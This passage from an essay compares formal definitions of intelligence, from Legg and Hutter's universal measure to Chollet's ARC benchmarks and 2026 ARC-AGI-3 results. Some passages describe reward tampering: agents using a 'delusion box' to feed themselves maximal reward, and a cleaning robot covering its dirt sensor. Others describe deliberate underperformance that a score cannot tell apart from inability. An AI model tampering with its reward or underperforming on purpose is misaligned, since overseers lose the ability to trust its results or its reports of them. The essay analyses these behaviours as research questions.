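An obvious repair is to have a single mixture of programs predict both the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and studied it in a very simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that certain sequences of actions prevent the predictor from ever settling on this rule. No program can generate such a sequence, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Joint AIXI therefore lacks a guarantee that its predictor will settle on the rule, though it may not fail in practice. Rescaling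 the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to one restores the guarantee for deterministic environments.

Wyeth and Hutter view an earlier solution, reflective AIXI, more favorably. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what other programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. The hypotheses can describe worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. Unlike exact AIXI, reflective AIXI can be approximated by a program that improves its answer for as long as it runs. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as its main limitation.

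Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, go further with "embedded" agents. These agents form hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agent, and predict their own actions along with everything else. This matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 dollars and the other player gets nothing. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting pays more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it cooperates, and both get 3 dollars.

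Legg and Hutter's formula does not count the advantage an embedded agent gains when its opponent resembles it, because every environment in the sum is fixed before any agent enters it. In the environment that contains a copy of the cooperator, the cooperator earns 3 dollars and an agent that always defects earns 5 against that same copy. Which agent is better at achieving its goals therefore depends on whether the opponent is held fixed or changes along with the agent.

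Embedding does not remove the earlier difficulties. Meulemans and colleagues show that it may make dogmatic beliefs worse, because an embedded agent can take a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. They also acknowledge that fixing the prior by program length only replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Some of their results hold for every machine, including a proof that an agent's policy and its environment are never independent under such a prior. But this result concerns priors and doesn't establish which of two agents is more intelligent.

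Legg and Hutter's formula is a precise definition once someone specifies a reference machine, and it can then be used in proofs and approximate tests. Its results depend on the choice of machine, much as a price index depends on which goods statisticians include. Statisticians can justify their selection by pointing to what people buy. Anyone who ranks agents with the formula needs a comparable reason for choosing a machine, and the mathematics does not provide one.

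## Whether the measure tracks ability or the pursuit of a goal

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, a score on the universal intelligence measure could still reflect either how much an agent is able to do or how faithfully it pursues reward. Legg and Hutter came close to this question when they set aside intelligence without an objective as unobservable and of no practical consequence. They wrote that the concrete kind of intelligence that interested them comes into effect only when an agent actively pursues an objective.

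The argument from this passage to their formula has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can observe intelligence, and it matters in practice, only when an agent pursues an objective.
2. Reward can represent any objective.
3. Therefore, the reward an agent collects across many environments measures its intelligence.

### Ability without an objective

The able person who hands in a blank sheet tests the first premise. The examiner learns nothing about her ability from her sheet, but he can look up her marks from last term or offer her fifty pounds to try again. Legg and Hutter could reply that he then observes her intelligence only when she has an objective. That is true of how he finds out about her ability, but she already had it on the morning she left the sheet blank, since she could have solved the problems then.

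People can sometimes find a machine's ability without giving it a goal. Suppose someone takes a strong chess program and adds a line of code that makes the program resign on its first move. It loses every game, but a programmer who reads the code can see that everything needed to find good moves is still there. Unused ability also has practical consequences if anyone could ever redirect it. In this case, anyone with access to the code could delete the line and have a strong opponent.

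The formula cannot measure ability of this kind. The function that represents an agent covers histories that never occur, so it includes what the agent would do in situations it never meets, but not what it would do with a different motive. In Block's terms, the function describes a disposition, not a capacity. The chess program with the extra line is represented by the same function as a program that can only resign, so the two get the same score on every reference machine. The formula therefore measures less than the word "ability" in the one-sentence definition implies.

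### Skill at avoiding reward

An agent that tries to fail can score far below its ability. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) works out what such an agent should score. The paper lets rewards range from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. It also gives every agent a "dual", which acts as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa.

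A game has two buttons and ten rounds. In one version, button A gives a reward of 0.1 and button B gives a reward of −0.1. In the mirror version, the signs are reversed. A learner presses A first, then keeps pressing it if the reward is positive and otherwise switches to B for good. The learner's dual keeps pressing A if the reward is negative and switches to B for good if it is positive.

| Agent | Total when A pays | Total when A costs | Sum |
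|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Learner's dual | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Agent that always presses A | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The dual learns how the game works as quickly as the learner does. Alexander and Hutter proved that the symmetry also holds across all the environments in the measure, so the dual's universal intelligence is exactly the negative of the agent's. The proof requires a reference machine that gives every environment the same complexity as its mirror image. They built one by making every program start with a keyword that determines whether the machine reverses the rewards. On other machines, the scores may not cancel. If the first version of the button game had twice the weight of the second, the agent that always presses A would score above zero without learning anything.

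Two equally skilled agents can therefore score at opposite ends of the scale because they have different aims. The measure tracks disposition as well as ability, as already seemed likely from the scores of AIXI and its reward-avoiding twin.

Alexander and Hutter also considered ignoring the minus sign on negative scores. Someone who answers every question wrong on a true–false test must know as much as someone who answers every question right. They quoted Socrates, who argued that an ignorant person who wants to lie may tell the truth by accident, whereas a wise person can lie consistently. They regarded the two scores as equally valid. The score with its sign measures performance, and the score without it measures how consistently an agent can push its reward to either extreme.

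Ignoring the sign of a score gives credit to someone who answers every question wrong, but not to someone who hands in a blank sheet. Alexander and Hutter proved that any agent whose actions do not depend on its past rewards scores exactly zero on a symmetric machine. They saw this as an advantage because it cancels blind luck, such as that of an agent that always presses A. But the proof also applies to a chess program that plays superbly without consulting any reward, and to a system that gives true answers however people reward it. For every environment that rewards true answers, another with the same weight punishes them. The measure therefore gives no credit for skill that does not respond to reward, whether or not the sign is ignored.

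Ignoring the sign also fails to identify a system that aims for a mediocre result. A person who knows all the answers to a hundred true–false questions can choose to get exactly fifty right, which is also a guesser's average. Repeating the test would distinguish her from a guesser, because her score would always be fifty while a guesser's would typically vary by about five in either direction. The formula does not capture this difference because it uses only the expected total.

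Skill at avoiding reward can still be useful. Alexander and Hutter point out that anyone who knew an agent's score was negative could reverse the rewards and get the same benefit from it as from its dual. This counts against the claim that ability has no practical consequence unless the agent pursues the right objective. The sign may be hard to find, though. They describe a symmetric machine dominated by one environment and its mirror image. The environment gives the agent a reward of 0.01, then −0.51 when it names a program, and then 1 if that program ever stops. The agent's total is therefore 0.5 or −0.5, so a general method for finding the sign would also determine whether any given program stops, which no general method can do. They leave open whether the sign is computable on some other symmetric machine.

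### Whether reward can represent any goal

Legg and Hutter wrote that, with a little imagination, seemingly any game, challenge, problem or test can be expressed in their framework. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from reinforcement learning, is a stronger version of this premise. It states that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines this hypothesis with McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

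Whether the hypothesis is true depends partly on what the reward may take into account. A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its present state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. In one of their examples, an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A waiter faces a similar task if he must serve red wine with one course and white with the other, in either order. Suppose his reward depends only on the present course and the wine he serves with it:

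| | First course | Second course |
|---|---|---|
| Red | *a* | *c* |
| White | *b* | *d* |

The two acceptable menus earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. The two unacceptable ones, red twice or white twice, earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs total *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable menus cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can make an agent on a grid keep moving in one direction without also specifying which direction.

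Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small worlds, most with four states and three actions, and defined each task by a set of acceptable ways to behave. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable Markov reward. They also provided efficient procedures for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

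A reward that depends on the history solves the waiter's problem, because his employer can pay him after the second course if the two wines were different. Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them is hard. But Legg and Hutter's environments can base rewards on the whole history, and one of their games rewards an agent for doing something different from its previous action. The 2021 result therefore limits the usual methods of reinforcement learning but not the universal intelligence measure.

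Even rewards that depend on the whole history can't express every goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries whose prizes are histories. They show that a history-based reward can represent these preferences if they satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
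- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B when the alternative prize is the same.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy these axioms, every history can be given a numerical value, and the reward for each step is the change in that value. The change can be negative, so this reward fits Alexander and Hutter's version of the measure more naturally than the 2007 version. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom about time. Roughly, adding the same experience before two different histories may change the strength of the agent's preference between them only by a fixed factor.

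Someone who neither ranks justice against mercy nor considers them equal violates completeness. A pension fund can violate independence if it wants the highest expected return with at most a 1 per cent chance of ruin. Suppose investment A has a 1 per cent chance of ruin and a high return, while B has no chance of ruin and a lower return. The fund prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the fund gets its chosen investment or C, which has a 2 per cent chance of ruin. Choosing A then gives an overall chance of 1.5 per cent, which is too high, while choosing B gives 1 per cent, so the fund now prefers B. A history-based reward can't express this goal, because a single history shows whether the fund was ruined but not how likely that was.

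In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw attention to both kinds of goals and urge researchers to consider other ways of describing goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a robot has a modal task if it must always be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there.

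The second premise therefore does not hold for every goal, but this is a limited problem for the measure. An agent that can achieve a vast range of goals that satisfy the axioms will probably also be good at achieving many that do not. A pension manager, for example, does not need a wholly different kind of intelligence to respect a limit on risk. The failure of the first premise is more serious, because adding goals to the measure would not help it detect an ability the agent does not use.

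### "Reward is Enough"

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximization of reward". In their example, a squirrel that only seeks to avoid hunger still needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. This claim about why agents have abilities is distinct from the reward hypothesis, which is about what goals are.

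Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and argued for rewards with several components. They also considered a single-number reward too dangerous a basis for an AGI that should respect human values. Abel and colleagues asked whether reward can produce the right kinds of thinking and not just the right behaviour. A look-up table that copies a successful agent's actions would receive the same reward as the agent, so we cannot tell from the reward alone which abilities produced the behaviour.

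Even if Silver and colleagues are right about how abilities arise, it does not follow that an ability exists only while it serves a reward. The squirrel may remember where its nuts are even when it is not hungry. "Reward is Enough" therefore gives a possible reason why intelligent agents would pursue reward, but it does not show that unused intelligence can be ignored.

### Where the goal sits

For Legg and Hutter, the agent's goal in a narrow sense is always to maximise reward. In a broader sense, its goal depends on the environment, and might be to win a game or solve a puzzle. But the function that represents the agent does not separately specify either goal, so it is more accurate to say that the formula scores every agent by reward than that every agent has reward as its goal.

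Other work on reward is clearer about whose goal is being pursued. Bowling and colleagues treat goals as subjective when the preferences belong to the agent and as objective when they belong to its designer. They adapt their result to both cases, so the mathematics of reward does not determine whether the agent wants anything. Abel and colleagues complained in 2024 that reinforcement learning has a standard model of an environment but none of an agent. Researchers can therefore easily specify a task precisely while saying little about the motives of the agent that performs it.

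A separate goal system, which Legg and Hutter considered more accurate, would let a tester change the goal while keeping the agent and its surroundings the same. This would make explicit the formula's unstated assumption that the agent responds to the goal it receives. It would not by itself reveal unused ability, because an agent that ignored the goal system would still score badly.

A separate goal system also has to be located somewhere. Legg and Hutter put the reward outside the agent so that the agent could not simply award itself the maximum, but in some of the environments that the measure includes, the agent's actions can still interfere with whatever produces the reward.

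Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied such interference in "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011). They gave several agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" that let an agent alter its own inputs before receiving them. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the highest reward, and would then care only about surviving. Agents that sought a particular goal or accurate predictions would also use the box. Only an agent that sought knowledge would not use it, because made-up inputs would teach it nothing.

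Suppose a cleaning robot can earn a total reward of 0.6 by cleaning a house, or 1 by covering its dirt sensor. The owner would say that a robot that covers its sensor has failed. The formula gives that robot the higher value in this environment because it counts the reward received, regardless of what the owner meant the reward to represent. Reward tampering is a failure only relative to a goal outside the formula, such as the owner's wish for a clean house. A high score can therefore reflect great skill at something nobody wanted, as Wiener feared would happen with machines given badly specified purposes.

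### Tasks, strength and money

The AI researcher Richard Ngo reworded the definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A reader objected that this was importantly different from Legg and Hutter's wording, and gave the example of a child who completes Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns, without any particular interest. Ngo answered that he had intended only a slight rephrasing. He argued that each environment already amounts to a task because it contains a reward function. He added that the agent's body also belongs to the environment, so the word "cognitive" keeps readers from thinking that a physically stronger agent is more intelligent.

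Ngo was right about the formalism, and the reader became less sure of the objection. But the example of the child still shows that the formula differs from the ordinary meaning of the words. In everyday English, a bored child may have the ability to do well on a task and not use it, while the formula would measure only how well the child did.

The reader also disliked defining intelligence so that having more of it is always better for an agent. In some situations, an agent that can prove it is less clever may do better because others trust it more. The reader wanted to be able to call the other agent smarter and then find out which one does better. Ngo agreed that a definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful. It could also recognise unused ability, although someone would first have to specify which processes count.

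The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raised a related problem with the one-sentence definition. A billion dollars would greatly improve a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would call the money intelligence. The same is true of physical strength, powerful friends and charm. A commenter replied that wealth is part of the state of the world, while reasoning is the only thing an agent brings to every environment. The post's author answered that strength and charm seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the person's body.

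The commenter had the better argument about the formula, which evaluates something like a learning algorithm. An algorithm may have social skills, but it can't be physically strong, because the environment determines what its actions can move. The author had the better argument about the sentence, which doesn't state that the agent's muscles and bank account belong to its environment.

The post also proposed another way to separate intelligence from resources. Intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that fit its values and carry them out, whereas wealth and charm mainly help it carry them out. A rich person with a mistaken plan may make the mistake on a larger scale. This distinction explains why money is not intelligence, but it works only for agents that have values, so it leaves unclear whether a system that wants nothing but answers hard questions correctly is intelligent.

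## Chollet's definition: efficiency in acquiring skills

Someone who learns chess in a month seems cleverer than someone who takes ten years to reach the same standard. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, drew on this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill at new tasks it gains from given prior knowledge and experience. He offered this as a useful standard for AI research and said explicitly that it was not the one true definition.

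### How to buy skill

Chollet divided Legg and Hutter's definition into two parts. He took "achieve goals" to mean skill at particular tasks, and "in a wide range of environments" to mean generality and adaptation. In his view, AI researchers kept measuring skill while hoping for generality. A person's skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have used some general ability to learn it. Deep Blue's skill isn't such evidence, because its engineers did the learning. Chollet regarded such a program as a product of intelligence, like a written proof.

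Developers can give a system skill without intelligence by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. Chollet illustrated the second method with a hashtable, a structure that stores outputs under their corresponding inputs. Given a new input, his hashtable returns the output stored for the most similar input it has seen. It can therefore handle small differences between inputs, but its fixed rule for judging similarity limits how large those differences can be, however much data it stores. It can still master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, because they can record enough situations, each with a suitable action, that every new situation is close to a recorded one.

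The hashtable resembles Block's gigantic look-up table but is slightly more capable, because it doesn't need an exact match. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to the hashtable. OpenAI Five, for example, had trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beaten top players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

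Chollet therefore wanted to measure generalisation, the ability to handle new situations. He distinguished local generalisation, such as recognising cats in new photographs, from broad generalisation, such as making coffee in any kitchen, and extreme generalisation, which extends to entirely new kinds of task. His measure requires what he called developer-aware generalisation, in which neither the system nor its developer has met the situation before. This excludes cases where a programmer has already seen a puzzle and written its solution into the program.

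### The case against a universal scale

Chollet called it "conceptually unsound" to aim for intelligence in an absolute sense, without specifying a scope of tasks. He compared general intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so a tester could extract a general factor of fitness from their results, but even the fittest person would die on Venus. Chollet argued that human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

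These examples show that people are specialists, but not that a universal scale is unsound. Legg and Hutter could accept a mediocre score for humans, and the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet also cited, does not apply to a measure that weights some environments more than others. His better argument is that valuing one scope of tasks over another is subjective. Universal intelligence supports this argument because it depends on a reference machine, and choosing the machine amounts to choosing which environments matter. Chollet proposed to make that choice openly by measuring AI on tasks that people find relevant and comparing it with people.

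### The system and the program it writes

In Legg and Hutter's framework, one agent both learns and acts. Chollet divided these roles between an intelligent system, which learns, and a skill program, which acts. For example, the intelligent system might be a procedure for training neural networks, and the skill program a trained network that plays one game.

A task presents situations, such as chess positions, and scores the responses. Training repeats five steps:

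1. The task generates a situation.
2. The intelligent system writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and sends feedback, which may reveal all, some or none of the score.
5. The intelligent system updates itself from the feedback, and the task moves on.

In the evaluation phase, the last skill program responds to new situations without help from the intelligent system. The program's skill is its average total score over all evaluations the task could generate. Chollet treated this separation as a way to measure what a system has learned by a certain point, since real learners keep learning during a test.

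The score resembles Legg and Hutter's reward, but the system does not have to receive it. An observer sets the score as a standard, and the framework does not require the system to pursue an outcome in the world. The intelligent system only writes skill programs, which might then steer a car or fill in a grid.

Chollet's definition still includes a goal. He assumed that the "goal" (his quotation marks) of the intelligent system (IS) is to generate highly skilled programs, and added, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." Legg and Hutter's formula leaves this kind of assumption unstated.

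### The formula

Chollet measured knowledge with Kolmogorov complexity, which he wrote as H. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill at a task. H(S) is its length in bits, and H(S | X) is the number of bits still needed to produce S when X is already available. Three fractions then describe how a system came to solve the task:

- **Priors (P)** are the part of S that the system's initial state already supplies: [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S).
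- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information in the training data that is still new to the system when it arrives. At each step this is H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data). The steps are added up and divided by H(S).
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the part of S that remains to be found even with the initial system and T, the shortest program that does perfectly in training: H(S | T, initial system) / H(S).

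The intelligence of a system is then the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

ω · θ · Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to that level and weights each by its probability p<sub>C</sub>. A system that succeeds after half of the likely courses therefore gets about half the credit.

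Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and the lessons in a course contain 80 of them. Two learners start with the other 20 bits. The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time, so its experience is 0.8. The slow learner needs to go through each lesson three times before it sinks in, and the information counts as new each time, so its experience is 2.4. Both end up with the same solution. Suppose also that the shortest program that does perfectly in training leaves 50 bits of the solution to be found, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. With ω and θ set to 1, and success certain, the formula gives the fast learner more than twice the slow learner's score. The table adds two systems with more built-in knowledge:

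| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Mostly built in advance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Entirely built in advance | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four end with the same skill. The last two score poorly mainly because the task is easy for a system that starts with most of the answer. Generalisation difficulty is at most 1 − P, so a system whose developers built in the whole solution gets no credit for the task.

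Universal intelligence would rank the four systems almost in reverse if this task were the only environment and gave reward from the first cycle. The system built in advance would collect reward immediately, while the slow learner would miss the most reward during training. Chollet's measure directly lowers a system's score for built-in knowledge, while Legg and Hutter's penalises it only indirectly, because a specialist fails in other environments.

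### Where simplicity stops helping

The two measures also treat simplicity differently. Chollet gave an example with two training points on a line: −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. Chollet concluded that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that was useless in the past.

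For Legg and Hutter, continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is a mark of intelligence because it follows the simplest rule. In Chollet's formula, if the shortest program that fits the training data also passes the evaluation, generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to anyone's score. The formula counts the bits needed to get from that program to one that passes the evaluation, but not the work of finding that program in the first place. This makes it hard to accept as an account of ordinary intelligence tests, where finding the simple rule is often the whole problem.

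The choice of reference machine probably affects Chollet's fractions less than Legg and Hutter's weights. Ten extra bits lengthen a 10,000-bit solution by only 0.1 per cent, but they would reduce a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Evaluators can still use Chollet's ω to value some tasks and ignore others, so his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, doesn't produce a single objective ranking. No one can calculate it exactly either, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

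Of the four test cases, the two measures agree about Deep Blue and disagree about the gigantic look-up table. A sufficiently large table can get almost any score for universal intelligence. Chollet's formula gives it zero for the conversations it contains, because it starts with all the replies. McDermott's table, which an automatic procedure makes from an intelligent program, also gets zero for this reason. Chollet can draw this distinction only because his measure includes a system's starting point as well as its behaviour, so an observer who sees only the finished performance cannot apply it.

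Chollet's definition does not penalize a system that only answers questions, since an answer is a response like any other. The definition assumes that the system is trying to produce good programs, so it does not cover the able person who hands in a blank sheet. If an examiner applied the formula to her anyway, she would score zero, as she would under Legg and Hutter's definition. Chollet's definition therefore describes ability only in systems that try, and it cannot distinguish lack of effort from lack of intelligence.

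### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. ARC assumes only "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects, numbers, geometry and agents that people may have from birth. The knowledge of agents includes recognising goals in other things, as when one shape seems to chase another, but the test-taker needs no goals beyond solving the puzzle.

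ARC is meant to keep the formula's terms constant, not to calculate the formula. It uses unfamiliar puzzles, gives everyone the same few examples and states which prior knowledge it assumes. Developers still found ways to bring in more prior knowledge. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent by continuing to train a model during the test.

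A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition, identified the refinement loop as the main development. The loop repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle in response to feedback, which resembles Chollet's picture of an intelligent system that writes skill programs.

By 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believed that training data had compromised both tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. This is the hashtable's strategy on a larger scale. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's code for matching numbers to colours although the prompt mentioned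 neither ARC nor the code. The model was therefore familiar with the format, but the quotation doesn't show how much of its score depended on that. The foundation still credited recent reasoning models with some real ability to adapt.

Preparation for a single format can give even a small model a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that was trained only on ARC data and solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge. The network solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, although those puzzles are also harder.

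### Agency in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that the first two versions of ARC-AGI measured "passive fluid intelligence". The third, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* aims to test "agentic intelligence", which it divides into four abilities. Exploration is getting information by acting. Modelling is turning observations into predictions. Goal-setting is identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. Planning and execution is working out how to reach such a state and correcting course along the way.

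This brought agency back into a line of research that had left it out. The argument for testing exploration doesn't require the agent to want anything, and neither does Legg and Hutter's objection to the passive C-Test. In the official test, the AI model still only produces text, and other software carries out the action specified in that text.

The foundation scores players by action efficiency. If a typical successful first-time player completes a level in *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. If people need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 50 gets 4 per cent. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck therefore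 scores 40 per cent, while one that finishes the game with twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent.

Action efficiency corresponds roughly to one term of Chollet's formula, experience. It does not measure thinking time or prior knowledge. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Large language models were trained on a great deal of text about games and programming, so his rule seems to exclude them. The best defence of testing them is that his formula counts only relevant knowledge, and the designers tried to make the private games unlike existing games and each other. How well this works is uncertain, because a general habit of looking for keys, doors and moving enemies might still help.

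### From half a per cent to 99.9

The official results come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation does not publish but must show to the companies whose models it tests. At the launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50 per cent. Two successors did no better: ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives them 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Scores then rose quickly:

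| Date (2026) | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the 25 public games under these conditions. Its score rose to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it.

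ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long records. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness. The article also warned against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because they come from different harnesses.

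The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. For comparing models with people, the adapter seems fairer because it lets a model retain its memory, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. Retained memory is not prior knowledge of the game, but a harness can also contain strategies that people wrote. Under Chollet's definition, those strategies give the model skill that it did not acquire itself. In early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one other game and left it at 0 on another.

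Claims from software makers need the same care. Strands Agents reported 99.95 per cent for Opus 5 with its own harness, more than three times the model's official score. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that an agent based on GPT-5.6 won every level of the public games. A second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42 per cent using manuals the first had written, which doesn't show how efficiently it could have learned the games without them. The foundation doesn't accept results on public games as evidence of general intelligence, and it released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

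The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. The foundation paid testers a fee plus five dollars for each game they solved. It left out the sessions of some who clicked through games with little effort, treating their poor results as poor evidence of their ability. The paper describes no similar allowance for an AI model that does not try.

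With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in action efficiency, but acknowledged that Astra had overtaken them. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games from little experience. People still rank ahead on other kinds of efficiency, such as cost, which Chollet thought might matter in some settings. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

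The way Astra works also resembles Chollet's distinction between a system and the programs it creates. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Chollet would place the intelligence in writing these programs, however skilled the programs themselves were.

### Finding a goal and setting one

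*ARC-AGI-3* says that an agent must determine what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". However, the official prompt includes the instruction "Your goal is to win." The model therefore starts with a goal and lacks only a description of what counts as winning. Each game's designer has already decided what counts, and a player who pursued some other appealing state would get no credit.

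A player who works out the win condition is inferring a goal that someone else set, much as Legg and Hutter's agents discover which actions an environment rewards. The inference may be difficult and may require the player to form subgoals, such as opening a passage to see what is behind it. But GPS also formed subgoals, and forming them does not show that a system has chosen its own ends.

A program can evidently win some levels without first inferring what counts as winning. The two leading entries in a 2025 preview competition tried as many actions as they could, to reach a winning combination by chance. The top entry scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games, far more than the leading language models scored on the full test at its launch, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the preview and the launch used different games.

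The foundation has described goal-setting in different ways. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it "a cornerstone of autonomy". The September report on Astra says only that agents must identify target states "with only sparse rewards", which fits the games better. It also concedes that the games' goals are closed-ended.

A test of goal-setting in the stronger sense would have to let players choose among several worthwhile endings, or decide that none was worth the effort. The examiner could then no longer score all players by their distance from one fixed ending. The examiner could still score how efficiently each player reached the ending it chose, but a player that chose to stand still would get a perfect score.

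## Definitions built on adaptation, prediction and open-ended development

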